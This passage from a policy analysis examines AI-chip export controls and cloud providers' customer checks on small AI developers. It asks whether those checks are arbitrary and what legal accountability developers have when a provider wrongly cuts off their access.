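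The Commerce Department's inspector general describes the "end-use checks" that BIS carries out as checks before a licence and verifications after a shipment. If each of the 25 officers made one visit a week, they would make about 1,250 a year for all controlled goods. An inspector can count the chips in a data center during a visit, but finding out who uses them from another country requires access to customer records and someone who can interpret them. The remote access rule has therefore given BIS a harder kind of inspection.

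It has also given BIS more licences to process. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that nearly 20 percent staff turnover and months-long reviews cut the number of licences BIS processed by about 25 percent. In a July 2026 letter, the Senate Banking Committee's ranking member asked Commerce about reports of delayed licences (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The same limited staff will also have to review applications from providers that want to keep existing restricted customers after the February 2027 deadline.

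Higher penalties can partly make up for rare inspections, because a provider has more to lose if BIS catches it. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. A new neocloud therefore faces larger fines for mistakes and gets less help avoiding them.

### Foreign rivals and safer small developers

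Export controls are meant to keep advanced computing power from foreign rivals. Supporters of customer checks often also want to make small developers safer. A check can help with one of these aims and do almost nothing for the other.

There is some evidence that export controls slow rivals. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Limited access to chips is a plausible cause, but American companies also started ahead and spent more. Chinese developers could legally rent chips abroad for nearly all of that time, so the gap is little evidence of how limits on renting would affect them. The gap might widen now that large rentals need a licence, though Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that developers with little compute can partly compensate by using it more efficiently.

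The remote access rule has reportedly led some lenders to withdraw from data centers with Chinese tenants. If those data centers never open, Chinese developers will have less foreign computing power, even if BIS inspects no sites. That reduced access would not yet affect the models they can build.

There is hardly any evidence that checks by providers make small developers safer. The 2024 draft never took effect, and no provider is publicly known to have stopped a dangerous training run.

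There are also reasons to expect these checks to have only a small effect. The best openly available models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A small developer can download one and modify it with a few chips, which a cloud provider would have little reason to notice. The compute a developer uses for training is an especially poor guide to a model's danger when someone else did most of the training.

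Record keeping is more likely to help because it doesn't depend on recognising danger in advance. But no public case has tested this either, and records would help investigators less if the developer had only modified a downloaded model. Governments could learn more by asking a few providers to record for a year which large runs they noticed, what they asked the customers, and whether the answers changed anything.

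## When a check on small developers is arbitrary

A check can stop the right customers and still treat others unfairly. A startup that waits three weeks for chips while its provider reviews its ownership papers may call the check arbitrary but mean only that it is slow or expensive. We therefore need a definition of "arbitrary" that lets us test whether a given check meets it.

### What counts as arbitrary

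A check is arbitrary toward a developer if at least one of these is true:

- **The burden doesn't follow the risk.** Developers who pose more of the danger that the rule addresses don't face closer checks than developers who pose less.
- **Like cases get different treatment.** Two developers pose the same risk, one has a harder time, and the difference doesn't serve the rule's purpose.
- **The decider has an interest in the outcome.** Whoever applies the check gains or loses from the result for reasons unrelated to risk.

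Someone with an interest in the outcome can still make the right decision, but nobody else can be sure that they decided fairly. This is why judges step aside from cases involving companies whose shares they own.

A rule can be strict or costly without being arbitrary. A ban on all training runs above 10^25 FLOP would be very strict, but it would not be arbitrary if runs of that size were more dangerous. A $50 fee for developers whose names begin with A to M would be arbitrary, even though the amount is small. Random inspections are a harder case. An inspector who visits one data center in ten treats similar operators differently, but they all have the same chance of a visit, and the uncertainty helps deter cheating.

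Whether a check is arbitrary also depends on which danger the rule addresses. Chinese ownership matters if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese companies, but it doesn't affect whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### The argument against checks through providers

The argument that these checks are arbitrary toward small developers has four premises:

1. Whether a developer faces a check depends mainly on who supplies its chips, who owns it and where the chips are.
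2. Those facts are a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.
3. Small developers are more exposed, because they rent while larger ones can own their chips or bargain over terms.
4. Some of the providers doing the checks compete with the developers they check, or own shares in those developers' competitors.

If all four are true, the burdens on small developers depend more on their place in the market than on their models. One way to test this is to compare two developers who trained the same model and differ in only one respect. The models are equally dangerous, so something else must explain any difference in treatment.

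### Renting chips and owning them

Suppose two American-owned startups in San Francisco each train the same model on 3,000 H100s for 90 days. One rents the chips from AWS for about $16.2 million. The other bought its own for $90 million, or $30,000 a chip, not including buildings and electricity.

The remote access rule applies to neither startup, and the 2024 draft on customer identification would have exempted both from its main duties. But AWS can question the renter, suspend its account or end its contract with 30 days' notice, and nobody has the same power over the owner. AWS is justified in having a policy for watching its customers, since their crimes could expose it to liability. But a government isn't justified in relying on such policies to control dangerous models, because a developer with another $74 million could escape them by buying its own hardware.

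Export controls often restrict buying chips more than renting them. A startup in Singapore now needs a licence to receive its own H100s, but usually not to rent chips that a local provider already has. That difference is defensible, since a provider can cut off a renter's access.

So the premise that renters are more exposed is true of providers' own terms, but it is often false of export controls.

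### Having a US parent

Suppose two startups in Singapore have trained the same model and each want to buy 500 H100s. One has a parent company based in California, and the other's parent is in Singapore. The second startup needs a licence, while the first can use the exclusion for US-headquartered companies, which Morrison Foerster says requires reporting by the exporter.

This licence is meant to stop buyers from passing chips on, so the models are irrelevant. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, but having an American parent only roughly indicates how likely a buyer is to pass chips on. A two-person Californian company with little money has less to lose than a Singaporean company with a $50 million business. BIS could treat them more equally by letting foreign buyers use the reporting route if they posted a large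 bond.

The result is stranger when the parent company is Chinese. In January 2026, BIS made Nvidia's H200s easier to sell to China. If a company in Shanghai wants the chips shipped there, BIS reviews the application case by case, but if it wants them shipped to its subsidiary in Singapore, BIS starts from a presumption of denial, according to its rule in the Federal Register (2026). The November rule doesn't appear to have changed this.

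This difference in treatment is the hardest of these to defend. The owner, the chips and the model are the same, and American officials could inspect a data center in Singapore far more easily than one in Shanghai, so the shipment to Singapore is, if anything, less risky. BIS might reply that sales to China come with conditions, such as a cap on volume, but it could attach the same conditions to a shipment to Singapore. It might also say that Chinese companies have used third countries to avoid its controls, but a company that applies openly for a licence isn't avoiding them.

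### Using a hyperscaler or a neocloud

Whether a startup needs a licence can depend on which provider it chooses, even when both providers follow the same rule. Suppose a Chinese-owned startup wants to rent 400 H100s, roughly half the remote access limit. It needs no licence at a neocloud with no other restricted customers, but it might need one at a hyperscaler where another Chinese company already rents 10,000 chips, if BIS adds the two customers' chips together.

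The startup's treatment would then depend on a company it has never dealt with. If customers were never added together, one company could divide a large cluster among ten shell companies, but BIS could deal with that by combining only customers that share owners or a project.

In Southeast Asia, the exclusion for US-headquartered companies may make a hyperscaler the easier choice for a developer with no Chinese ties. But the developer may then be renting from a competitor, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, unlike most neoclouds, build their own models.

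### Providers with stakes in rival developers

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, based partly on internal documents. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists these publicly reported sums:

| Cloud company | Developer | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
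|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the company, and a month later Microsoft also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

FTC staff warned that a cloud company with such a stake "might consider limiting access to computing resources" for other developers. They also found signs that small developers were already struggling to get chips. One cloud company complained internally that "a few large customers" on steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips and hoarding them. A cloud company wrote in 2023 that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips in short bursts and couldn't sign long contracts.

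These documents show that small developers were at a disadvantage, but not that anyone treated them arbitrarily. A provider with too few chips has an ordinary commercial reason to prefer a customer that commits for three years. The documents also date from a severe shortage, and the staff did not know whether that provider could serve startups better by 2025.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and soon afterwards its chair, voted to publish the study but objected to the part about possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because the staff had looked at only three partnerships in under a year. The criticism is fair, and the staff themselves wrote that measuring the effect on competition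 was beyond the study's scope. But it does not undermine the evidence from the investments and internal documents, which establishes only that some providers have a motive to hold back their partners' rivals.

The strength of this motive depends on how much the refusal would protect the cloud company's stake and how much profit it would forgo. Suppose the company owns a quarter of a leading developer and would make $5 million in profit by renting 3,000 chips to a small one. It would gain from refusing only if the small developer would otherwise reduce the leading developer's value by more than $20 million. It would also have to expect that the small developer couldn't quickly get the chips elsewhere, such as from a neocloud.

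Switching isn't always that quick. Amazon and Google design AI chips that customers can use only through their clouds, so a startup that wrote its software for those chips would have to rewrite part of it before moving. Even OpenAI was apparently still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies became partners, according to the FTC.

The conflict extends beyond hyperscalers. SpaceX rents chips to Reflection AI and, since merging with xAI in early 2026, also builds the Grok models. If it ended Reflection's lease and cited a safety concern, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the concern was genuine. There is no sign that SpaceX has considered doing this, and it also rents chips to Google and Anthropic, which are much stronger competitors than Reflection.

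### What competition authorities have found

A provider's interest in the outcome matters less if its customers can easily leave, and European and British authorities have found that cloud customers often can't. In June 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. A gatekeeper under the Act is a large platform that other businesses need in order to reach their customers, which differs from Kraakman's use of the word.

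The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes AWS and Azure as the EU's two largest cloud services and says high switching costs seem to lock in their customers. It adds that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor" when businesses choose a cloud service.

*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that the decision was in draft. The Commission had still not announced it by 6 December, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply after a decision.

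Designation would help small developers in one respect. The Act bars a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them, so Microsoft couldn't use data on a startup's chip rentals to plan its own models. But the Act's duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not clouds. The Commission is separately investigating whether the Act's duties suit cloud services. Google's cloud isn't part of the case.

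Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that under 1 percent of customers switched providers each year. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", which would have let the regulator impose binding rules on them.

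In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue this for now, as Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* explains. It accepted commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on interoperability and the fees for moving data out. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* calls these commitments non-binding. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* is more sympathetic to the decision, noting that the market has no single monopolist and that Google, Oracle, IBM and Alibaba also compete in it.

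These market shares may overstate the hyperscalers' power over AI developers, because they cover all cloud services, including hosting for websites and company databases, and a developer who needs H100s can also rent them from neoclouds. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance* reports that the CMA thought AI had only a limited influence on cloud competition in 2025 but would become more important. Neither authority was investigating whether providers use customer checks against rivals.

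### Compliance costs by size of company

Compliance usually costs small companies more in proportion to their size, because much of the work is the same however big the company is. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that American banks with less than $100 million in assets spent 8.7 percent of their non-interest expenses on compliance, compared with 2.9 percent for banks with $1 billion to $10 billion.

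The pattern isn't universal. The economists Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang used jobs data to estimate the share of wages that American employers spent on regulatory work from 2002 to 2014. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees, perhaps because many rules exempt the smallest firms while the largest can spread the cost. If cloud computing were similar, a mid-sized neocloud might be worse off than a tiny reseller or Amazon.

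There are no comparable measurements for AI developers facing checks by their providers. A rough calculation shows what to expect. Suppose answering a provider's questions costs any developer $10,000 in legal fees and staff time, and chips cost $2.50 an hour:

| Rental | Rent | Cost of the check as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 chips for 30 days | $14,400 | 69% |
| 500 chips for 90 days | $2.7 million | 0.4% |
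| 3,000 chips for 90 days | $16.2 million | 0.06% |
| 40,000 chips for 90 days | $216 million | 0.005% |

For the three larger developers, the fee is trivial, and a delay would hurt them more than the fee. For the team with eight chips, the check costs more than two-thirds as much as the rent, even though a rental that small is the least likely to produce a dangerous new model, so the burden doesn't match the risk. Applying the check only above a minimum rental size fixes most of the problem, which is a point in favour of the remote access rule and against the 2024 draft.

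### Replies to the charge

Defenders of these checks can point out that the largest developers also face direct rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act that most small developers don't have, so a small developer may well have the lighter load overall, even with an intrusive provider. But this doesn't justify treating the two San Francisco startups differently. They are equally small, and neither trains enough to reach those laws' main thresholds, but only the one that rents computing power has a provider.

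Another reply is that every rule relies on proxies. A speed limit applies to good drivers too, because the police can't test each driver's reflexes. Providers can't reliably learn what a model is for, so this is a strong defence of counting chips, or of asking where a company is based when the aim is to restrict China. It is weaker when a better proxy would be no harder to use. BIS already knows who owns the subsidiary in Singapore, and would learn nothing extra by treating it more harshly than its parent in Shanghai.

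Providers also want customers, which limits how far they will go to hurt a rival. Google has sold computing power to Anthropic for years while competing with it. The incentive to keep customers is weakest during a chip shortage. It also depends on the customer's size, since Google would lose much more business by turning away Anthropic than by turning away a startup that uses 500 chips.

A small developer can be as dangerous as a large one, for instance if it removes the safeguards from a downloaded model, so being small is no reason for exemption. A government worried about what small developers might build would have to ask the same questions of anyone with 3,000 chips, whether rented or owned, and it could find the owners through the companies that sold them the chips.

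## Who answers when a cloud provider acts as a regulator

If a provider wrongly cuts off a small developer, it may reply that a government rule left it no choice, and the government may reply that the provider made the decision. Accountability here means four things the developer might want:

- notice that it is losing access
- reasons specific enough to dispute
- a hearing before someone independent of the provider and the officials involved
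- a remedy, such as getting the chips back or receiving compensation

What US law offers depends on why the provider acted:

| | Provider's own choice | Choice made under a legal duty | Choice made under informal government pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whatever the contract promises | Usually the same | Perhaps of the cut-off, but not of the pressure |
| Reasons | Whatever the contract promises | A licence applicant gets some, but its tenants don't | None, unless a lawsuit uncovers them |
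| Independent hearing | A court, on contract or antitrust claims | A court, but on very narrow grounds under export law | A court, if the developer can show that officials used threats to suppress speech |
| Remedy | Damages, within the contract's limits | Rarely anything from the government | An order to stop the pressure; damages are unlikely |

### When private conduct counts as the government's

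The US Constitution's guarantees of due process, free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches restrain governments, not private companies. Under the "state action" doctrine, courts treat a company's conduct as the government's in only a few situations, mainly when the government compelled the specific decision, when officials and the company acted together, or when the company was doing a job that traditionally only governments do, such as running elections.

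The closest precedent for a cloud customer is *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), in which a private utility in Pennsylvania had cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity for not paying. Jackson claimed a constitutional right to notice and a hearing. The Supreme Court disagreed because the state had not ordered the cut-off, even though it regulated the utility heavily. Four years later, the Court ruled that a city-owned utility in Memphis did have to give its customers notice and a way to dispute their bills. A developer renting from Amazon is in Jackson's position, but with a slightly weaker case because Amazon has no local monopoly.

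### Parler's case against Amazon

A customer may be unable to regain service while it sues a cloud provider that chose to drop it. In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to make Amazon restore service to the social network Parler while the case continued. Parler had not claimed a violation of its First Amendment rights, and Rothstein noted that those rights exist only against a government.

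Parler argued that Amazon had broken their contract by not allowing 30 days to fix any breach. The contract mentioned 30 days, but the next clause let Amazon end the agreement immediately whenever it had the right to suspend service, and any breach gave it that right. Parler didn't deny that some posts broke Amazon's rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. A developer that had broken no rules would have a better argument.

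Parler also accused Amazon of conspiring to help Twitter, but it had almost no evidence, and Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service. The antitrust provision Parler relied on requires an agreement between separate companies, so it wouldn't cover Google acting alone to protect its Gemini models from a startup that rents Google's chips. The startup would have to prove illegal monopolization, which is much harder.

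Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction". Rothstein thought this might count as irreparable harm, but noted that Parler had admitted money could make up for much of it. Under this reasoning, a court might refuse to restore a developer's access to chips because damages would be enough, but the developer's contract might rule out damages for lost profits, as Amazon's current agreement does.

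### Decisions made under a legal duty

Suppose a neocloud refuses to serve a startup because it believes the remote access rule requires a licence. If the government had ordered this refusal, it would probably count as state action. But the neocloud normally has to judge for itself where the startup is based.

In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court treated a similar judgement as private. Nursing homes in New York had decided that some patients on public insurance needed less care, and the patients claimed a right to a hearing before the homes moved them. The state required the homes to review patients' needs, and it cut patients' benefits to match the homes' decisions, but the Court held that the state was not responsible for the medical judgements behind the transfers. A vaguer rule therefore makes it harder for developers to hold the government responsible for a cloud provider's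 mistakes, because the provider has to rely more on its own judgement.

A startup could challenge the rule itself, but its chances depend on the statute behind it. The 2024 draft on customer identification relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and courts can review decisions under that law on ordinary grounds, such as whether the agency ignored important evidence. But Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a court generally can't strike down the remote access rule for being arbitrary or for skipping public comment.

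Companies can still argue that an export decision violates the Constitution or goes far beyond what Congress authorised. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried the second argument after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. The judges said a company must show that BIS plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. BIS's theory that a data centre "transfers" chips by signing a new customer is questionable but might well survive that test.

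Inside BIS, a licence applicant has more rights. BIS must tell the applicant that it plans to refuse the licence, explain why as far as national security allows, and give it 20 days to respond. The applicant can then appeal, but only to the official who runs BIS. A company facing a civil penalty can get a hearing before an administrative law judge. The applicant or penalized company is usually the exporter or the data center, and the data center's tenants have no part in the proceedings.

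A developer that officials name directly may do better. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, restricting defense contractors' use of its models for military work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. A California judge found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The results were mixed, but judges examined the government's reasons.

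### Pressure without a rule

Officials can also get a developer cut off by threatening its provider. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that in 2018 she offered executives at Lloyd's of London a deal in which her agency would be less interested in other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

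The Court ruled unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if the NRA's account was true. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten its business partners to punish or suppress its speech. Courts identify a threat by considering factors such as the official's authority, the wording of the message and how the recipient reacted. A neocloud that needs licences for its next chips could easily see a call from BIS about a particular customer as a threat.

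Vullo objected that insurance is an ordinary business relationship, not speech. That did not defeat the claim, because the NRA alleged that she aimed to suppress its views. The same reasoning could cover rented chips if the developer showed that officials were trying to suppress speech. A startup would have a strong claim if officials wanted its chatbot offline for criticising the president, but it would probably lose if they were worried about hacking or Chinese ownership.

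Even after the Supreme Court's decision, the NRA couldn't get damages from Vullo. In July 2025 a lower court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. Mealey's' *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) reports that the judges cited the weak link between enforcement against another company and harm to the NRA's speech. The Supreme Court declined to review the case again in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Officials who pressured a cloud provider could try the same defence, though the law is clearer for anything they have done since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision.

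The developer also needs evidence that the government pressured its provider. In November 2026 the federal government agreed to a permanent court order that bars it from pressuring companies to remove an app for sharing videos of immigration raids, according to *VICTORY* by FIRE, the free-speech group that represented the app's creator. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) reports that proof was unusually easy to find because the Attorney General had boasted on television about the government's demands. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, by contrast, people who accused the Biden administration of pressuring social networks lost for lack of evidence. If a provider mentions only "compliance concerns", a startup may never learn that an official called.

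### Constitutional limits on monitoring developers

A check can also violate a developer's rights by revealing too much about its work. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing cloud providers to inspect customers' data could be an unconstitutional search under the Fourth Amendment. The amendment doesn't restrict searches a provider makes for its own reasons, but it may restrict those it makes for the government.

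Courts have mostly worked out this distinction in cases about images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court therefore held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned customers' files. Lu thinks the 2024 draft on customer identification would also pass, because it required providers to report what they knew but not to search. Lu is probably right, although the draft also required providers to list their tools for detecting large training runs, which a court might see as pressure to look for such runs.

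Some courts have ruled that if software flags a file and no employee opens it, the police need a warrant to open it, though other courts have disagreed. If a cloud provider's software flagged a training run, officials might similarly need a warrant to inspect the model.

The main counterargument is that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court let police record the numbers a suspect dialled, because the phone company already had them for its own purposes. The Court made an exception for mobile-phone location records in 2018, partly because people can hardly avoid creating them. Lu accepts that payment details and usage logs would probably get no protection, but thinks encrypted code and data should.

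Lu's distinction seems sound, though courts haven't settled how the amendment applies to encrypted cloud data. The distinction leaves most existing and proposed checks intact, because they mainly require providers to know who the customer is and how many chips it rents. It would matter much more if a government wanted providers to judge what a model can do.

Lu also makes a First Amendment argument about the provider's own speech. The government can usually require a company to report plain facts, such as the length of a training run, but it would have more trouble forcing a provider to say whether it thinks a model is dangerous. Lu also argues that making a provider write software to break its own encryption would be compelled speech. This is the most doubtful part of the argument, because critics reply that such code performs a function and expresses no opinion. Apple raised the issue in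 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI unlocked the phone another way before a court could settle the question.

These rights may not help a developer that has lost access to its chips. Only the provider could make the compelled-speech argument, and courts usually respond to an illegal search by excluding the evidence from a criminal trial, which would not restore a cloud account. The startup in Warsaw might not have Fourth Amendment rights, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico. It is less clear whether that ruling applies to a foreign company's data on machines in the United States.

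### Rights in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that stores information for its customers to explain a suspension if it acted because that information was illegal or broke its terms. The explanation must cover the facts, the rule involved, any use of automated tools, and how to seek redress. Cloud services can count as storage, so this requirement probably covers a developer that loses its account because of a model saved there. It probably doesn't cover a suspension imposed because it is unclear who owns the developer, since that reason is unrelated to the stored information.

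The Act's stronger rights, to an internal complaint process and an independent dispute body, apply only to online platforms that spread information to the public. A company renting out chips isn't one, so the Warsaw startup might get reasons but no independent hearing under the Act.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. Customers normally have to give at most two months' notice, and the transition can then take up to 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unworkable. The Act covers services that provide on-demand access to a shared, flexible pool of computing resources. An ordinary cloud account fits that description, but a three-year lease on a dedicated cluster may not.

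### Ways to make someone answer

Publishing the criteria would be the easiest reform. BIS could explain, for example, how it classifies a Cayman Islands company whose executives work in Hangzhou. A company that moves its real management out of China to meet the criteria has arguably done what the rule requires, even though the usual objection to publishing them is that companies would arrange their affairs to pass.

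Safe harbours can help or harm developers, depending on what they protect. A provider would have much less reason to cut off a customer during a review if it were promised no penalty for continuing to serve them. But protecting providers that cut customers off by mistake would encourage cutoffs, because it could take away the developer's contract claim.

Yearly transparency reports on suspensions would do little to help a developer that is currently offline. If a neocloud had made only three suspensions, its report might also reveal who the customers were. A regulator could prevent this by combining figures from several providers.

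The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a bill by Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden, would address informal pressure by letting people sue federal agencies and officials who coerce online services or AI companies over lawful expression. It would allow up to 60 days of early evidence-gathering in some cases and create a log of officials' contacts with these companies. These measures would help people prove that officials applied pressure, but they probably wouldn't help a startup that lost access to chips over hacking risks or ownership.

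An independent appeal body could be much faster than a court if it had technical staff and short deadlines. It should cover only cut-offs for safety or regulatory reasons, because disputes over unpaid bills don't need a special tribunal. Its decisions would also have to bind the provider. Under the Digital Services Act, the independent dispute bodies cannot impose a binding settlement, so a platform can lose and still refuse to restore an account.

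In the most complete reform, the government would make each decision under its rules, and the provider would only carry it out. The decision would then clearly be state action, and a developer with constitutional rights could demand due process. National security wouldn't excuse the government from giving reasons. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company, should have been able to see and answer the unclassified evidence before President Obama ordered it to sell its wind farms near a Navy site.

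But BIS is already slow to process licences, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows that officials can act without explaining themselves. Giving BIS the decision would improve accountability only if BIS had to meet deadlines and someone independent could overrule it. It also wouldn't help a developer whose provider acted under its own terms. In those cases, a sensible minimum would be a right to be told the reasons and to get a copy of the weights.

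### A wrongful suspension on day 40

Suppose a Singapore startup has rented 1,500 H100s for 90 days in an American neocloud's data center in Malaysia. On day 40, the neocloud's software wrongly matches the startup's main shareholder to a Hangzhou company with a similar name. The neocloud suspends the account and sends an email citing "export compliance".

Under current law, the startup might not learn about the mistaken match. BIS has made no decision, so the startup has nothing to appeal. The neocloud used its own judgement, so a constitutional claim would probably fail even if the startup had American owners. The startup can sue for breach of contract, and its case is better than Parler's because the startup broke no rule. But the contract may let the neocloud suspend a customer on a reasonable suspicion, even a mistaken one.

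Rothstein ruled ten days after Parler sued. If the startup sued on day 43 and got a ruling as quickly, it would by then have lost 13 days of computing, worth $1.17 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. It might still lose the case, and even if it won, the neocloud might have rented the chips to someone else.

Now suppose BIS made the decisions, with a safe harbour for providers and an independent appeal panel. On day 40 the neocloud blocks outgoing transfers, so that nobody can take the weights, and sends the match to BIS and the startup. Training continues under a temporary authorization. The startup sends its shareholder register the next day, and BIS has until day 47 to decide. If BIS misses the deadline, the authorization continues, so the delay doesn't interrupt training. BIS spots the mistake on day 45, and the startup loses no computing time.

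If BIS wrongly confirmed the match, the neocloud would stop the run but keep the latest saved copy of the weights. The panel would have ten days to decide. If the startup won, the government would pay $90,000 a day for the idle chips, and the neocloud would have to resume the rental.

The main drawback of this design is that a company that really was restricted could train for up to another week. It couldn't download the model in that time, so the security risk would be small. A provider that saw an attack under way could still suspend the customer at once, with a review the next day.

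BIS could publish the ownership test and create the temporary authorization itself by amending the remote access rule. Congress would probably have to pass a law to create a panel that could overrule BIS and to pay compensation.
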